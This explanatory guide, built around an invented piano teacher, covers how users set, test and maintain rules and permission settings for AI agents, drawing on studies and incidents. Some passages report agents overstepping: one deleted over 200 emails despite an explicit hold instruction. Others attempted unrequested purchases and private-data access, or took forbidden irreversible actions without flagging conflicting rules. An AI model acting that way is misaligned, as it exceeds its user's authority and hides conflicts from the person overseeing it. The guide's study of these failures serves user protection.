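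The last step is to answer contrast cases, and some direct evidence suggests that questions help. When Zhang and colleagues let their best method ask up to three questions per site, wrong actions fell from 12.4 to 11.1 per 100 jobs in new scenes and from 6.9 to 5.2 in mostly repeated ones. Trying to choose the questions more cleverly brought no improvement. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) also found that questions before acting prevented large early mistakes. But when people's preferences changed, agents that relied on those questions kept high confidence in the old preferences and seldom asked again. Agents that received corrections after acting recovered better, so Ruth may still need to object later even if she answers the questions well now.

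The simple example needs four cases, but most people will tolerate only a few, so two or three is a compromise. Ruth asks the agent to suggest variations on the father's email where it is unsure what she would want. It offers three, which are invented for this report, like the rest of her story.

| The same father, except that he | Does her wording cover it? | What Ruth wants |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a copy of a receipt | No | The agent can answer |
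| Asks to pay two weeks late | Unclear | Leave it to her |
| Complains about the teaching and doesn't mention money | No | Leave it to her |

The complaint shows that money was only part of her reason. What she really wants is to handle any email in which a careless reply could cost her a pupil, but the agent might judge that risk differently from one email to the next. So she names the situations instead and puts the new rule in her custom instructions:

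"Don't answer clients who dispute a bill, ask to pay less or later, or complain about lessons. A careless reply could lose me a pupil. Tell me the email is waiting. You can still send receipts and tell people when a payment is due."

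## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

Ruth's new rule about disputed bills is only advice, but her "Always ask" setting will still hold any reply the agent drafts. That includes every harmless reply about lesson times, and she would like to see fewer of those. She has to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which it must bring to her first, and which it must never take.

### Two confidence levels

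Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, gave users a version of this choice in the early 1990s. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes agents that sorted email and answered meeting invitations. Each agent recorded how its user dealt with each message. When a new message arrived, the agent looked up the most similar past examples, predicted what the user would do and calculated a confidence level for that prediction.

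*Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems* (Fleming and Cohen, 1998) describes a procedure that it credits to a 1994 article by Maes. The user set two thresholds for the agent's confidence. If its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggested the action. If it was above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent acted without asking and kept a record that the user could inspect.

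The confidence formula compares examples that support the prediction with examples that don't:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ ÷ n₁) ÷ (d₂ ÷ n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) ÷ N

N is the number of examples the agent looks up. Of those similar enough to count, n₁ had the predicted action and n₂ had a different one. d₁ is the distance from the new message to the closest example with the predicted action, and d₂ is the distance to the closest example with a different one. A smaller distance means a closer match.

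Suppose a message arrives from a music shop and the agent looks up five similar examples. Ruth filed four of them under "Shop", the closest at a distance of 0.2, and did something else with the fifth, which was at a distance of 0.6. The confidence is (1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.6) × 5/5, or 0.92. For a second message, only three examples are similar enough to count. Ruth filed two of them under "Shop", the closest at 0.4, and did something else with the third, which was at 0.5. The confidence is then (1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.5) × 3/5, or 0.36.

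With these invented thresholds, the agent would do the following:

| Predicted action | Tell-me | Do-it | At confidence 0.36 | At confidence 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File the message | 0.30 | 0.80 | Suggests it | Files it |
| Delete the message | 0.30 | 0.95 | Suggests it | Suggests it |

Maes and Kozierok let users set a do-it threshold for each action, which is how confident the agent must be to act without asking. The thresholds are separate because some actions, such as deleting, are harder to undo and so have a higher threshold.

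A confidence threshold for acting without asking is useful only if the agent's confidence tracks its accuracy. In tests with simulated users, seven scheduling agents became confident in most of their correct predictions and had little confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. These agents based their confidence on counts of examples. A language model can also report its own confidence, but language models predict their own behaviour poorly. The permission menus in today's products sort actions by kind rather than by confidence.

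Fleming and Cohen noticed that when two actions seemed about equally good, Maes's agents did nothing, without telling the user. In their example, a message from David Fleming about a hockey pool could go in either the "David" folder or the "Hockey" folder. They proposed a third threshold for deciding when a question was worth interrupting the user, and a box to hold questions that could wait. They also wanted the agent to consult a separate list of fixed rules before calculating anything, partly because people can read a rule more easily than a calculation. They did not test this design on users.

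### An instruction with no enforcement

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, lost control of an agent called OpenClaw. She had told it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). It deleted more than 200 emails. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X (quoted in Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She had to run to the computer that hosted it.

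Yue had first tested the agent on a small practice inbox, where it behaved well for weeks. She called it a "rookie mistake" to then use it on her real inbox. Ahmed reports that the real inbox was too large for the instructions she had used in the trial, and mentions "compaction effects", which probably means that the software shortened the conversation and lost her instruction.

The agent later admitted breaking the rule and promised it wouldn't happen again (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*), but the admission doesn't explain what went wrong.

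This incident shows how an advisory rule can fail even after a successful trial, though one incident can't show how often agents do this. An enforced rule on deletion would have held the first email until Yue approved, whether or not her instruction was still in the prompt. It would also have let her use her phone to stop the agent, provided the approval requests reached her there. But if the software had required approval for each email separately, she would have received more than 200 requests and might have stopped reading them long before the end.

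### How software applies a permission rule

To apply an "allow", "ask" or "never" rule, the software has to identify what kind of action each tool call takes, which isn't always obvious from the tool's technical name.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that sits between an agent and the services it uses. It works in four steps:

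1. When the agent connects to a service, the program receives a list of the service's tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads each entry and labels the tool by what it can do, such as spend, send or delete. It also notes whether the tool handles sensitive data and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.
3. When the agent makes a tool call, the program holds the call and looks up the user's rules for that tool's labels.
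4. The program runs the call, asks the user or blocks it. If several rules match, it applies the strictest.

A tool that buys a concert ticket and emails it to a friend could be labeled as both spending and sending. If Ruth allows spending but forbids sending, the program blocks the call. If no rule matches, or the model's reported confidence in its labels is low, the program asks her.

The agent can't get around a "never" rule by arguing, but the rule works only if the tools are labeled correctly. To check the model's labels, Yan had three people label 120 tools, used 20 of them to refine the model's instructions, and tested the model on the other 100. The model agreed with the people on the main action for 90% of those 100 tools and produced exactly the same set of labels for 69%.

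Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The remaining misses were the model's high-confidence mistakes.

Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rates may be lower for everyday tools. They could also be higher when someone disguises a dangerous tool with a misleading description, which the test didn't cover. The labels aren't entirely stable either. When the model labelled ten difficult tools ten times each, five got more than one action label, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed.

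The model also labels tools rather than individual calls, so a "manage files" tool gets the same labels whether the agent is renaming a folder or emptying it. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary by itself.

### Three permission designs compared

Yan also tested how people use permission rules. In the test, 113 US adults who did not work in the software industry each supervised a pretend assistant through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and evening planning.

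The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task. For example, it tried to buy a lounge pass and to read the person's bank transactions to help with budgeting.

Each participant used one of three designs:

- With approval of every action, the person allowed or denied all 18.
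- With automated review, a model let eight actions run and referred ten to the person. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach.
- With standing rules, the person first chose allow, ask or never for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

Approval requests described the action in the same plain words in every design. Yan fixed the categories and the model's decisions in advance, so the labelling errors described above could not affect the results.

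| | Every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote standing rules had the weakest protection against overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Nearly all necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

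Standing rules reduced the number of approval requests, but the time they saved was so small that it could have been due to chance. Writing the rules takes time only once, so the saving might grow over a longer period.

People felt about equally in control with all three designs, so Ruth can't judge her settings by how in control she feels.

### Why the standing rules did worse

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, putting off those decisions until the agent asked. They chose "never" for 16 rules and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories.

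The group faced 245 attempts at overreach (seven for each person). "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. People had to decide on the other 199, and they approved 133 (67%). So about nine in ten of the overreaching actions that ran were ones a person had approved when asked.

| Overreach | Approved: every action | Approved: automated review | Approved: standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
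| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People with standing rules blocked less overreach because they approved a larger share of the requests they were asked about. Their frequent use of "ask" doesn't explain the gap, since people who had to approve every action were in effect using "ask" for everything, and they did best. If the standing-rules group had approved overreach at the same 40% rate, about 80 of the 199 requests would have gone through. With the 15 automatic ones, that makes 95 out of 245, so the group would have blocked about 61%, almost exactly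 what the other group achieved. The frequent use of "ask" does explain why standing rules gave no extra protection.

One possible reason for the higher approval rate is that the strictest people had chosen "never", so they saw no requests and only more lenient people were left to answer. That would raise the approval rate, but it can't explain the overall result, because the 40% figure for blocked overreach already includes everything the "never" rules stopped. When Yan adjusted for the preferences participants had stated before the task, the gap in approval rates between standing rules and automated review narrowed only slightly, from 20.6 to 19.5 points.

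Tiredness doesn't fit the results either, because the people who answered the most requests approved the smallest share of the overreaching ones. But a session of about 11 minutes can't show how people would respond after months of requests.

Yan's study can't identify the cause. Writing the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, so they looked less carefully afterwards. But in that case they might also have reported feeling more in control than the others, and they didn't.

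People also sometimes changed their minds when asked to approve a specific action. In 56 cases, a participant first said the assistant should never take an action, then chose an "ask" rule for its category, and later received a request to approve it. Participants approved 24 of the 56 requests.

People were reluctant to choose "never" partly because the categories were broad. A ban on spending would have stopped the airport ride as well as the unwanted lounge pass. But both actions involving private information were overreach, so a ban there would have blocked nothing useful. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for that category, while 23 chose "ask", though they couldn't know what the assistant would try. If everyone had banned access to private information and changed nothing else, 36 fewer overreach actions would have run. The group would then have blocked 54% of overreach actions, the same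 share as with automated review.

### How far to trust the result

No real money or messages were at stake, so people may have approved a $25 lounge pass more casually than they would with their own card. "Overreach" means only that the person hadn't asked for the action, so users would not always prefer to have more of it blocked. Someone who approves travel insurance may want it, and the near-unanimous approval for calling the airport suggests that many people found the call helpful.

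The software assigned the first participants to groups at random, but Yan later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, so the assignment wasn't fully random. Among the 94 people from the first stage, the gaps were slightly larger, at 25.0 points compared with approval of every action and 19.0 compared with automated review. The later recruits therefore didn't create the result. However, only 16 of those 94 people wrote standing rules.

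The comparison with automated review is also less certain. A study that makes several comparisons is more likely to find a difference by chance. After correction for this, the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the difference from automated review did not (p = 0.068).

The three designs differed in who wrote the rules, when people made decisions, and how many decisions they faced. Because the study compares whole designs, it can't show that writing rules itself makes people careless.

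### The case for each design

Requiring approval for every action blocked the most overreach, and it shows the person the amount and the recipient each time. But people in that group still approved 40% of the overreach, and the more an agent does for someone, the more time they spend on approvals. At the study's average of about eight seconds per request, 100 actions a day would take about 13 minutes to approve.

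Over time, people also stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem among users of its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These users are mostly programmers, so the figures may not apply to someone like Ruth. Feng and colleagues add that an agent might word its requests in a way that nudges people towards approval. Yan's neutral descriptions ruled out that possibility.

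With automated review, a model makes the routine decisions so that the person can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Anthropic introduced it in Claude Code in March 2026 as a preview for teams (*Auto mode for Claude Code*), and by August had made it the default on most paid plans. Anthropic reports research, some by outside groups, suggesting that automated review is safer than the way a typical user handles approval requests. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but Yan's results make it plausible, since the model identified all seven cases of overreach and the people then approved 46% of them.

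The disadvantage is that a reviewer's mistake can go unnoticed. Yan's reviewer happened to catch everything, but in another test Yan cites, automated permission systems missed some overreach when instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The user also hasn't chosen the standard the reviewer applies.

Standing rules let the user choose the standard, and a firm rule works even while she is asleep or in a hurry. A "never" rule applies the same way every time, however persuasive the request. It is also blunt, because a category such as "spending" includes both errands the user wants done and purchases she doesn't want. People respond by choosing "ask", which gives up the main advantage of a standing rule, that it works without their attention.

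The designs also work together. Claude Code normally applies the user's permission rules first and uses automated review for actions the rules don't cover. But while automated review is on, it ignores "allow" rules so broad that they would let the agent run almost anything. A similar combination for non-programmers would have a few firm rules for clearly safe or clearly dangerous actions and would use "ask" for the rest.

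Yan suggests ways to make firm rules easier to choose. Before a user picks "ask", the product could show which actions it will ask her about and how often. If she keeps approving messages to the same person, it could offer to allow messages to that person alone. For actions she can undo, it could show a short countdown and go ahead unless she cancels. Yan didn't test these ideas. In an experiment with simulated users that Yan cites, a rule drawn from one decision didn't always suit a later case.

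### Choosing a rule by cost, reversibility and frequency

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how software can decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read an email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and could fill in the appointment. Horvitz assigned a value to each possible outcome, such as acting when the user wanted it or acting when they didn't. The program should choose the option with the highest average value, given that probability. Typically, this means acting if the probability is high, asking if it is middling and doing nothing if it is low. The worse an unwanted action would be, the higher the probability must be before the program acts.

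A simplified version is enough for Ruth. She counts the nuisance of one approval request as 1 and compares everything else with that. If she catches every mistake when the agent asks her, letting it act alone is better when:

chance that the action is unwanted × harm if it is unwanted < 1

If a user thinks an unwanted booking is as bad as 20 requests for approval, she should let the agent book without asking only if fewer than 1 in 20 of its bookings are unwanted. If she thinks an unwanted email to a parent is as bad as 200 requests, the limit is 1 in 200.

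Yan's participants did not catch every mistake, and neither will she. Let w be the share of unwanted actions that she would approve anyway. Each request then costs her, on average:

1 + (chance that the action is unwanted × w × harm)

Suppose the agent wants to pay someone new, 2% of such payments are unwanted, and one of those would be as bad as 5,000 requests. If she always reads carefully, w is 0 and the average burden of "ask" is one request per payment. With "never", she has to make the 98% of payments she wants herself, and if each takes as much effort as ten requests, the average burden is 9.8 requests. "Ask" becomes worse than "never" once she would approve more than about 9% of the unwanted payments. In Yan's study, even the most careful group approved 40% of the overreach, though people would surely look harder at a real payment to a stranger.

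Ruth doesn't need to do this calculation for every setting. Her numbers would be guesses anyway, and three plain questions cover most of it.

If a mistake would do very little harm, she can allow the action. If even one mistake would do more harm than she could accept, she should choose "never" and do the job herself.

An agent's mistake does less harm if the user can easily undo it and notices it in time. She can sometimes replace a permanent action with a reversible one, such as moving an email to the bin instead of deleting it. Horvitz similarly advises designers to have software do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain.

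The choice depends partly on how often the action comes up. "Ask" suits rare actions, because a few requests a month are easy to read properly. If an action is both frequent and risky, a narrower rule is usually best, such as one that covers a single recipient or has a spending limit. If the product doesn't offer one, the user has to put up with the requests.

Here is what Ruth decides, assuming that her product has a separate setting for each row.

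| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can she undo it? | How often | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look at her calendar | Very small | Nothing to undo | Many times a day | Allow |
| Book or move a lesson | An awkward apology | Usually | A few times a day | Ask for now, then allow |
| Send an email | Possibly a lost pupil | No | About ten times a day | Ask |
| Order from her usual music shop | The wrong edition | Yes, by returning it | Once or twice a month | Ask |
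| Pay someone new | Possibly a lot of money | Rarely | A few times a year | Never |
| Move an email to the bin | Small | Yes, for a while | Daily | Allow |
| Delete an email permanently | A lost record | No | Almost never | Never |

Email was the setting she wanted to relax, but her menu has only one setting for all outgoing mail, so she can't allow emails about lesson times without also allowing emails about disputed bills. She could make that distinction in the custom instructions, but those are only advice to the agent. She keeps email on "ask" until the product offers a narrower permission, such as one to email a particular parent.

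Booking was a closer decision. Her rewritten ten o'clock rule passed all 15 trials it covered, but that result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 18%, and her limit is 5%. While the setting is on "ask", each real booking counts as another trial. After about 60 bookings without a mistake, she can switch to "allow" for the kind of requests she has been getting. Requests where nine is the only time available may be rare among those 60, so she should test that case separately before she switches.

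If her product had only one setting for all changes to her mail, she couldn't let the agent move messages to the bin but forbid it to delete them permanently. She would choose "ask" for both, since the setting has to suit the more dangerous action.

She also checks that the software sorts actions as she expects, since it may misjudge what a tool does. She sends herself a test email and tells the agent to delete it permanently, which the software should block. If the email disappears, the software may have put the tool in the wrong category, or the agent may have deleted it through her webmail in a browser.

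Ruth will still have to answer some requests. Yan's participants mostly faced actions that sounded helpful, so a useful habit is to ask "Did I ask for this?" before "Is this a good idea?" No study cited here has tested whether that helps. A week later, Ruth tells the agent to order a book of scales for a new pupil. The agent asks her to approve the book and also a metronome, because the pupil's parent had mentioned trouble keeping time. The metronome is cheap and might well be useful, but she asked only for the book, so she denies the request and tells the agent to order the book alone.

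## Checking a repair and maintaining the rules

Ruth has now rewritten her ten o'clock rule, added an exception for deliveries, written a rule about disputed bills and changed several permissions. After each edit, she needs to check that the agent handles the corrected case properly, that it still handles a similar case she didn't mean to change properly, and that it still follows her older rules, which the edit could conflict with.

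### Testing an edit in pairs

*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a test like this on a small model that reviews an agent's actions. The model reads a set of policies, which whoever runs the agent can edit without retraining the model. The researchers tested whether its verdicts would follow the edits.

One policy let public announcements go to company staff or partner organisations, and the edited version allowed only company staff. An announcement to a partner is a target, because the edit changes the right answer from "allowed" to "forbidden". The same announcement to a company address is a control, because both versions allow it.

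The researchers wrote 30 targets and 30 controls, covering five kinds of rule. The model judged separately whether each action complied with the policy and whether it was safe.

| | Policy verdict correct | Safety verdict correct |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Controls | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The test needed both targets and controls, because the safety verdict made no errors on the targets and the policy verdict made none on the controls. Six of the nine policy errors concerned how long to keep data. When the researchers cut the limit from 90 days to 30, the model still judged 90 days compliant. The safety verdict got those six cases right, but it called 14 days unsafe both before and after the edit, though both limits allowed it. Checking only whether the answers to the controls had changed would have missed that error, so each control also needs a known correct answer.

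An overall score can also hide a failure, as the average did in Ruth's earlier trials. In a related test, the researchers split categories of action into narrower ones. The model classified 20 of 24 actions correctly, but it misclassified all four that depended on the new distinction.

These error rates are weak evidence of how leading agents would perform, because the model is small and the researchers invented the cases. Editing a policy can also change the model's verdict without changing what the agent may do, because a separate check decides whether each action runs and doesn't use the edited policies. Ruth's set-up has the same gap, since her custom instructions don't change her permission settings.

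### One pair for the delivery exception

Ruth's exception reads "Deliveries can come at any time." Her target case is a music shop's offer to deliver a piano stool between eight and ten. Before the edit, the agent should ask her about the offer, and afterwards it should book the slot. For the control case, she changes one detail, so the shop offers to send someone to repair the stool during those two hours. She would have to let them in and show them the problem, so the agent should still ask. She also includes a case for her rule about bills.

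She runs each case five times without the exception and five times with it. Bookings are still set to "ask", so an approval request for an early slot counts as an attempt to book. The results are invented.

| Case | Right answer after the edit | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: the shop delivers the stool | Book it | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Control: the shop repairs the stool | Ask Ruth | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
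| Older rule: a parent wants to pay late | Leave the email to Ruth | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The exception works for deliveries, but the agent now also applies it to repairs. If Ruth had tested only the delivery, she might not have found this out until a repairer arrived at half past eight. She changes the exception to "Parcels can come at any time, but ask me about repairs and other visits before ten." All three cases now pass, and she saves them with their correct answers so she can rerun them after later changes.

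### How rules interfere with each other

Two rules can each pass their own tests and still conflict. Suppose Ruth is away until Wednesday 16 December, and on Tuesday a parent emails to dispute a bill. Her away rule requires the agent to answer the first email from each current pupil's parent, but her billing rule forbids it to answer clients who dispute a bill. The agent can't follow both, and neither rule specifies which takes priority.

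One rule can also trigger another, even if neither mentions the other. If Ruth asks the agent to mark medical appointments as "Away" in her calendar, an hour at the dentist will trigger the away rule, which uses the same calendar. A parent who writes during that hour may be told that Ruth will reply tomorrow.

One rule can also stop another from working. Ruth's "Always ask" setting holds every outgoing email, so her automatic away replies won't go out until she approves each one on her phone.

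### Tools that find conflicts in home automation

EUDebug, the debugging tool built by Corno and colleagues, checks each new trigger-action rule against the existing ones. It starts from the new rule's trigger and follows every resulting action, along with any further rules those actions set off. It warns the user about loops and about actions that contradict or duplicate each other. It recognises contradictions using a catalogue of each action's purpose, which records, for example, that setting a thermostat to "Away" lowers the temperature and setting it to "Home" raises it.

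The 15 students in the study had no programming experience. They entered 12 prepared rules, which produced five problems. After each warning, they could keep or discard a rule.

| Problem | Discarded the rule |
|---|---|
| Arriving home turns a lamp both on and off | 14 of 15 |
| Leaving work locks a door, which arms a camera, which unlocks the door | 15 of 15 |
| Three services copy a photo to each other endlessly | 12 of 15 |
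| Playing a song posts about it twice | 13 of 15 |
| Arriving home turns a lamp on twice, once with changing colours | 3 of 15 |

Most people kept the last rule because they didn't mind the result, which is a sensible reason. But some discarded a rule without understanding the problem. Four people gave reasons for rejecting the door rule that didn't involve the chain leading up to it. Six misunderstood the loop, and some of them thought the photo would merely appear twice. A step-by-step simulation seemed to help with the loop, although people chose whether to open the simulation. Everyone also saw the warnings, so the study can't show how many problems people would have noticed without them.

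These interactions may be common. *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) describes a checker called iRuler. In one of the paper's examples, one rule opens the windows when a room gets too hot, and another turns on the heater at a spoken command. A burglar who can trigger the heater can therefore get the windows open. The researchers had no access to real households' rules, so they assembled plausible sets using the install counts of 315,393 published IFTTT rules. Using iRuler, they found at least one potentially harmful interaction in 66% of the sets. These are potential faults in invented homes, so the share of real homes with a fault could be quite different.

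People who know that something is wrong may still repair the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues, who watched 30 people fix rules in a simulated home, saw false beliefs about how rules interact in 7 of the 50 sessions without special tools, and all seven repairs failed. Some people thought that a rule with the opposite action would cancel the faulty one. To stop a blind from opening at night, they added a rule to close it at ten, but the original rule could still open it at eleven. Ruth would make the same mistake if she tried to stop early bookings by adding "Cancel anything before ten". Other participants thought that rules ran in the order of the list, or that a condition added to one rule applied to all of them.

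With one of the researchers' tools, people marked on a timeline what should or shouldn't have happened, and the software suggested repairs. They did significantly better than the unaided group on three of the five tasks, but took about 11 minutes per task instead of 5. Suggested repairs also led people to misread rules, which happened 46 times in the 100 sessions with either of the study's two tools and once in the 50 sessions without them. The researchers suspect that people misread rules more easily when they didn't write them. If so, the same would apply to notes an agent writes about its user.

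### Why free text is harder to check

EUDebug can compare rules because users build them from a menu. Even with menus, Wang and colleagues had to analyse written descriptions to work out which actions could set off which triggers. Ruth writes her rules as free text, and no catalogue lists "answer the first email" and "don't answer" as opposites. Her two rules also conflict only when a parent disputes a bill while she is away, so a checker would have to generate and test that case to find the conflict.

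The number of comparisons also grows quickly. A list of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 rules make 45 pairs and 20 rules make 190. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (Dong, Sampath and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for 91 rule files that engineers wrote for a programming agent, which imply about 15 rules per file, or 105 pairs. When a fifteenth rule is added, checking only that rule against the others takes 14 comparisons instead of 105.

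*Arbiter* (2026) describes a checker for the instructions that companies give their agents. Claude Code's instructions were divided into 56 blocks, and comparing every block with every block for five kinds of problem would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks. Filters, such as one that skips blocks about unrelated matters, cut this to between 100 and 200. The checker found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions in which one passage required the model to always use its to-do list and another banned the list during certain jobs. If a professional team can miss contradictions like these, Ruth probably will too.

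Automatic checks also raise false alarms. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), a program flagged 28 conflicts in instruction files for programming agents, and a researcher who read them confirmed 16. Vague rules may be impossible to check. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a conflict as two instructions that nobody could follow at once, such as "Respond in English" and "Respond in French". Its test leaves out rules too vague to have a clear opposite.

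### When no rule says which comes first

If nobody finds a conflict in advance, the model has to resolve it and may not tell the user. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, gave three open-weight models 52 tasks in which a saved memory contradicted a skill. In some tasks, the memory forbade an action that the skill required. Llama 3.3 70B took the forbidden action in 97% of those runs, and GPT-OSS-20B took it in 28%. In conflicts over facts or procedures, all three models followed the skill more often when it appeared closer to the task in the text. In 89% of all runs, the model did not mention the contradiction.

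Pandey then told the models that skills always take precedence. GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action in 90% of runs, and these actions included irreversible ones such as deleting accounts. The models did not always obey the new instruction, however. A company might add such an instruction to settle trivial disagreements and unintentionally override its users' safety rules.

A narrow statement of priority is safer. Dong and colleagues quote a rule that the agent should match the surrounding code and that this "takes precedence over general style guides". Ruth can likewise end her rule about bills with "This applies even when I'm away." That settles the December conflict without changing her other rules.

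She can also ask the agent to report conflicts. According to *ConInstruct* (2025), models are good at spotting contradictory instructions when asked to look for them, but usually don't mention them otherwise. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) reports that agents with contradictory memories are weakest at asking for clarification. A plain request may help a lot. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), one added sentence told two programming agents to point out each mismatch between a project's documentation and its code. Both agents reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs. The result doesn't show whether they overlooked other conflicts, and the test didn't involve email, but the sentence is easy to add. Ruth's version is "If two of my instructions disagree, tell me which ones and ask me before acting."

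### What deletion leaves behind

Ruth has switched off the note "Ruth prefers the cheapest option" and now wants to delete it. Deleting it takes seconds, but the system may learn the same preference again if the source it learned from is still there.

OpenAI stores a saved memory separately from the chat it came from, so deleting one leaves the other in place. Anthropic describes the same separation for Claude.

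| What the user does | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original chat, file or email |
| ChatGPT: deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory | The chat, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: turns memory off | ChatGPT stops personalising its answers from memory | Past chats, which may produce new memories if the user turns it on again |
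| Claude: deletes a chat | The chat goes | Memory entries that came from it |
| Claude: pauses memory | Claude stops using and adding to memory | All existing entries |

To remove something from ChatGPT completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI warns that changes can take time to spread through its systems. In Claude, a user who deletes a memory should also consider deleting the original chat, because on paid plans Claude can search past chats.

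Ruth's order for printer paper also left a receipt in her email, which she keeps for her taxes. She deletes the note and the chat, then adds her own rule: "Choose the cheapest option for office supplies only." If the agent infers the old preference again, it will at least have her stated limit in the prompt. She repeats the Schubert test a few days later, in case the deletion hadn't fully taken effect.

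### Rules that change without the user

Ruth's list can go out of date even if she never edits anything. OpenAI's newer memory keeps rewriting its summary, so a detail she checked in November may be reworded or gone by December.

Claude's memory can also change after a passing remark. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions that a deadline has moved, and Claude takes the new date into account in the next conversation. But if Ruth remarks that early mornings are fine this week, the agent could save a preference that conflicts with her ten o'clock rule long after the week ends.

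Memory entries can also disappear. Some organisations limit how long Claude keeps data, and entries that haven't been updated within that period are deleted. Anthropic says that parts of an entry can be deleted while the rest stays, so a rule could in principle lose its exception.

A model update can change how the agent interprets the rules even though their wording stays the same. Pandey's models handled the same instructions in opposite ways, but they came from different companies, and successive versions of one company's model may differ less. Still, Ruth can't tell from her settings page whether a new model treats her rules as the old one did, so she has to rerun her saved cases.

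### Version history and undo

A version history keeps earlier wordings of a rule, ideally with dates. OpenAI offers one for saved memories on some plans and platforms. Anthropic lets users export Claude's memory as a backup. This is worth doing before a reset, which permanently deletes every memory.

A history is most useful for finding what changed just before a problem began. If the agent starts accepting early repairs the day after Ruth adds her delivery exception, she can check that exception first and then go back to a wording that passed her tests.

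Undoing a change restores the old text but doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email, and the old wording may work differently with a newer model. Comparing versions can also mislead, because nearly identical wording can produce different behaviour, as Zhao and colleagues showed with home rules. A good record therefore includes test cases. Ruth keeps hers in an ordinary document, with entries such as "2 December. Limited the delivery exception to parcels, because the agent was accepting early repairs. Test again with: stool delivery, stool repair."

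### A maintenance routine

The times below are rough estimates for someone with about a dozen rules.

| When | What Ruth does | Time | What a product could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each edit | Runs a target, a control and an older case, and records the change | 10 minutes | Suggest the control, run the cases and save the old wording |
| Monthly | Compares the memory list with last month's copy | 5 minutes | Show which entries are new, changed or missing |
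| Monthly | Deletes expired rules and asks the agent which of the others could clash | 5 minutes | Check each new rule against the existing ones |
| Monthly, and after a model update | Runs her saved cases again | 10 minutes | Run them automatically and report only the failures |

With two edits a month, this takes about 40 minutes a month, or eight hours a year. That is a lot for someone who uses an agent to save time. Ruth can reduce it by deleting rules she hardly needs and, if mistakes would do little harm, by doing the monthly steps every three months. The estimate includes one run of each case, which will catch only frequent failures, so a rule that could do serious harm needs more runs.

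A product could take over most of this work, since it already stores the wording of the rules and could run the cases in a copy of the user's calendar and mailbox without affecting the real ones. The user would still have to supply the right answers, because software can't determine on its own whether Ruth minds a repairer coming at half past eight. The best time to ask her is when she makes the correction. The product could then save her answer and use it in every later test.
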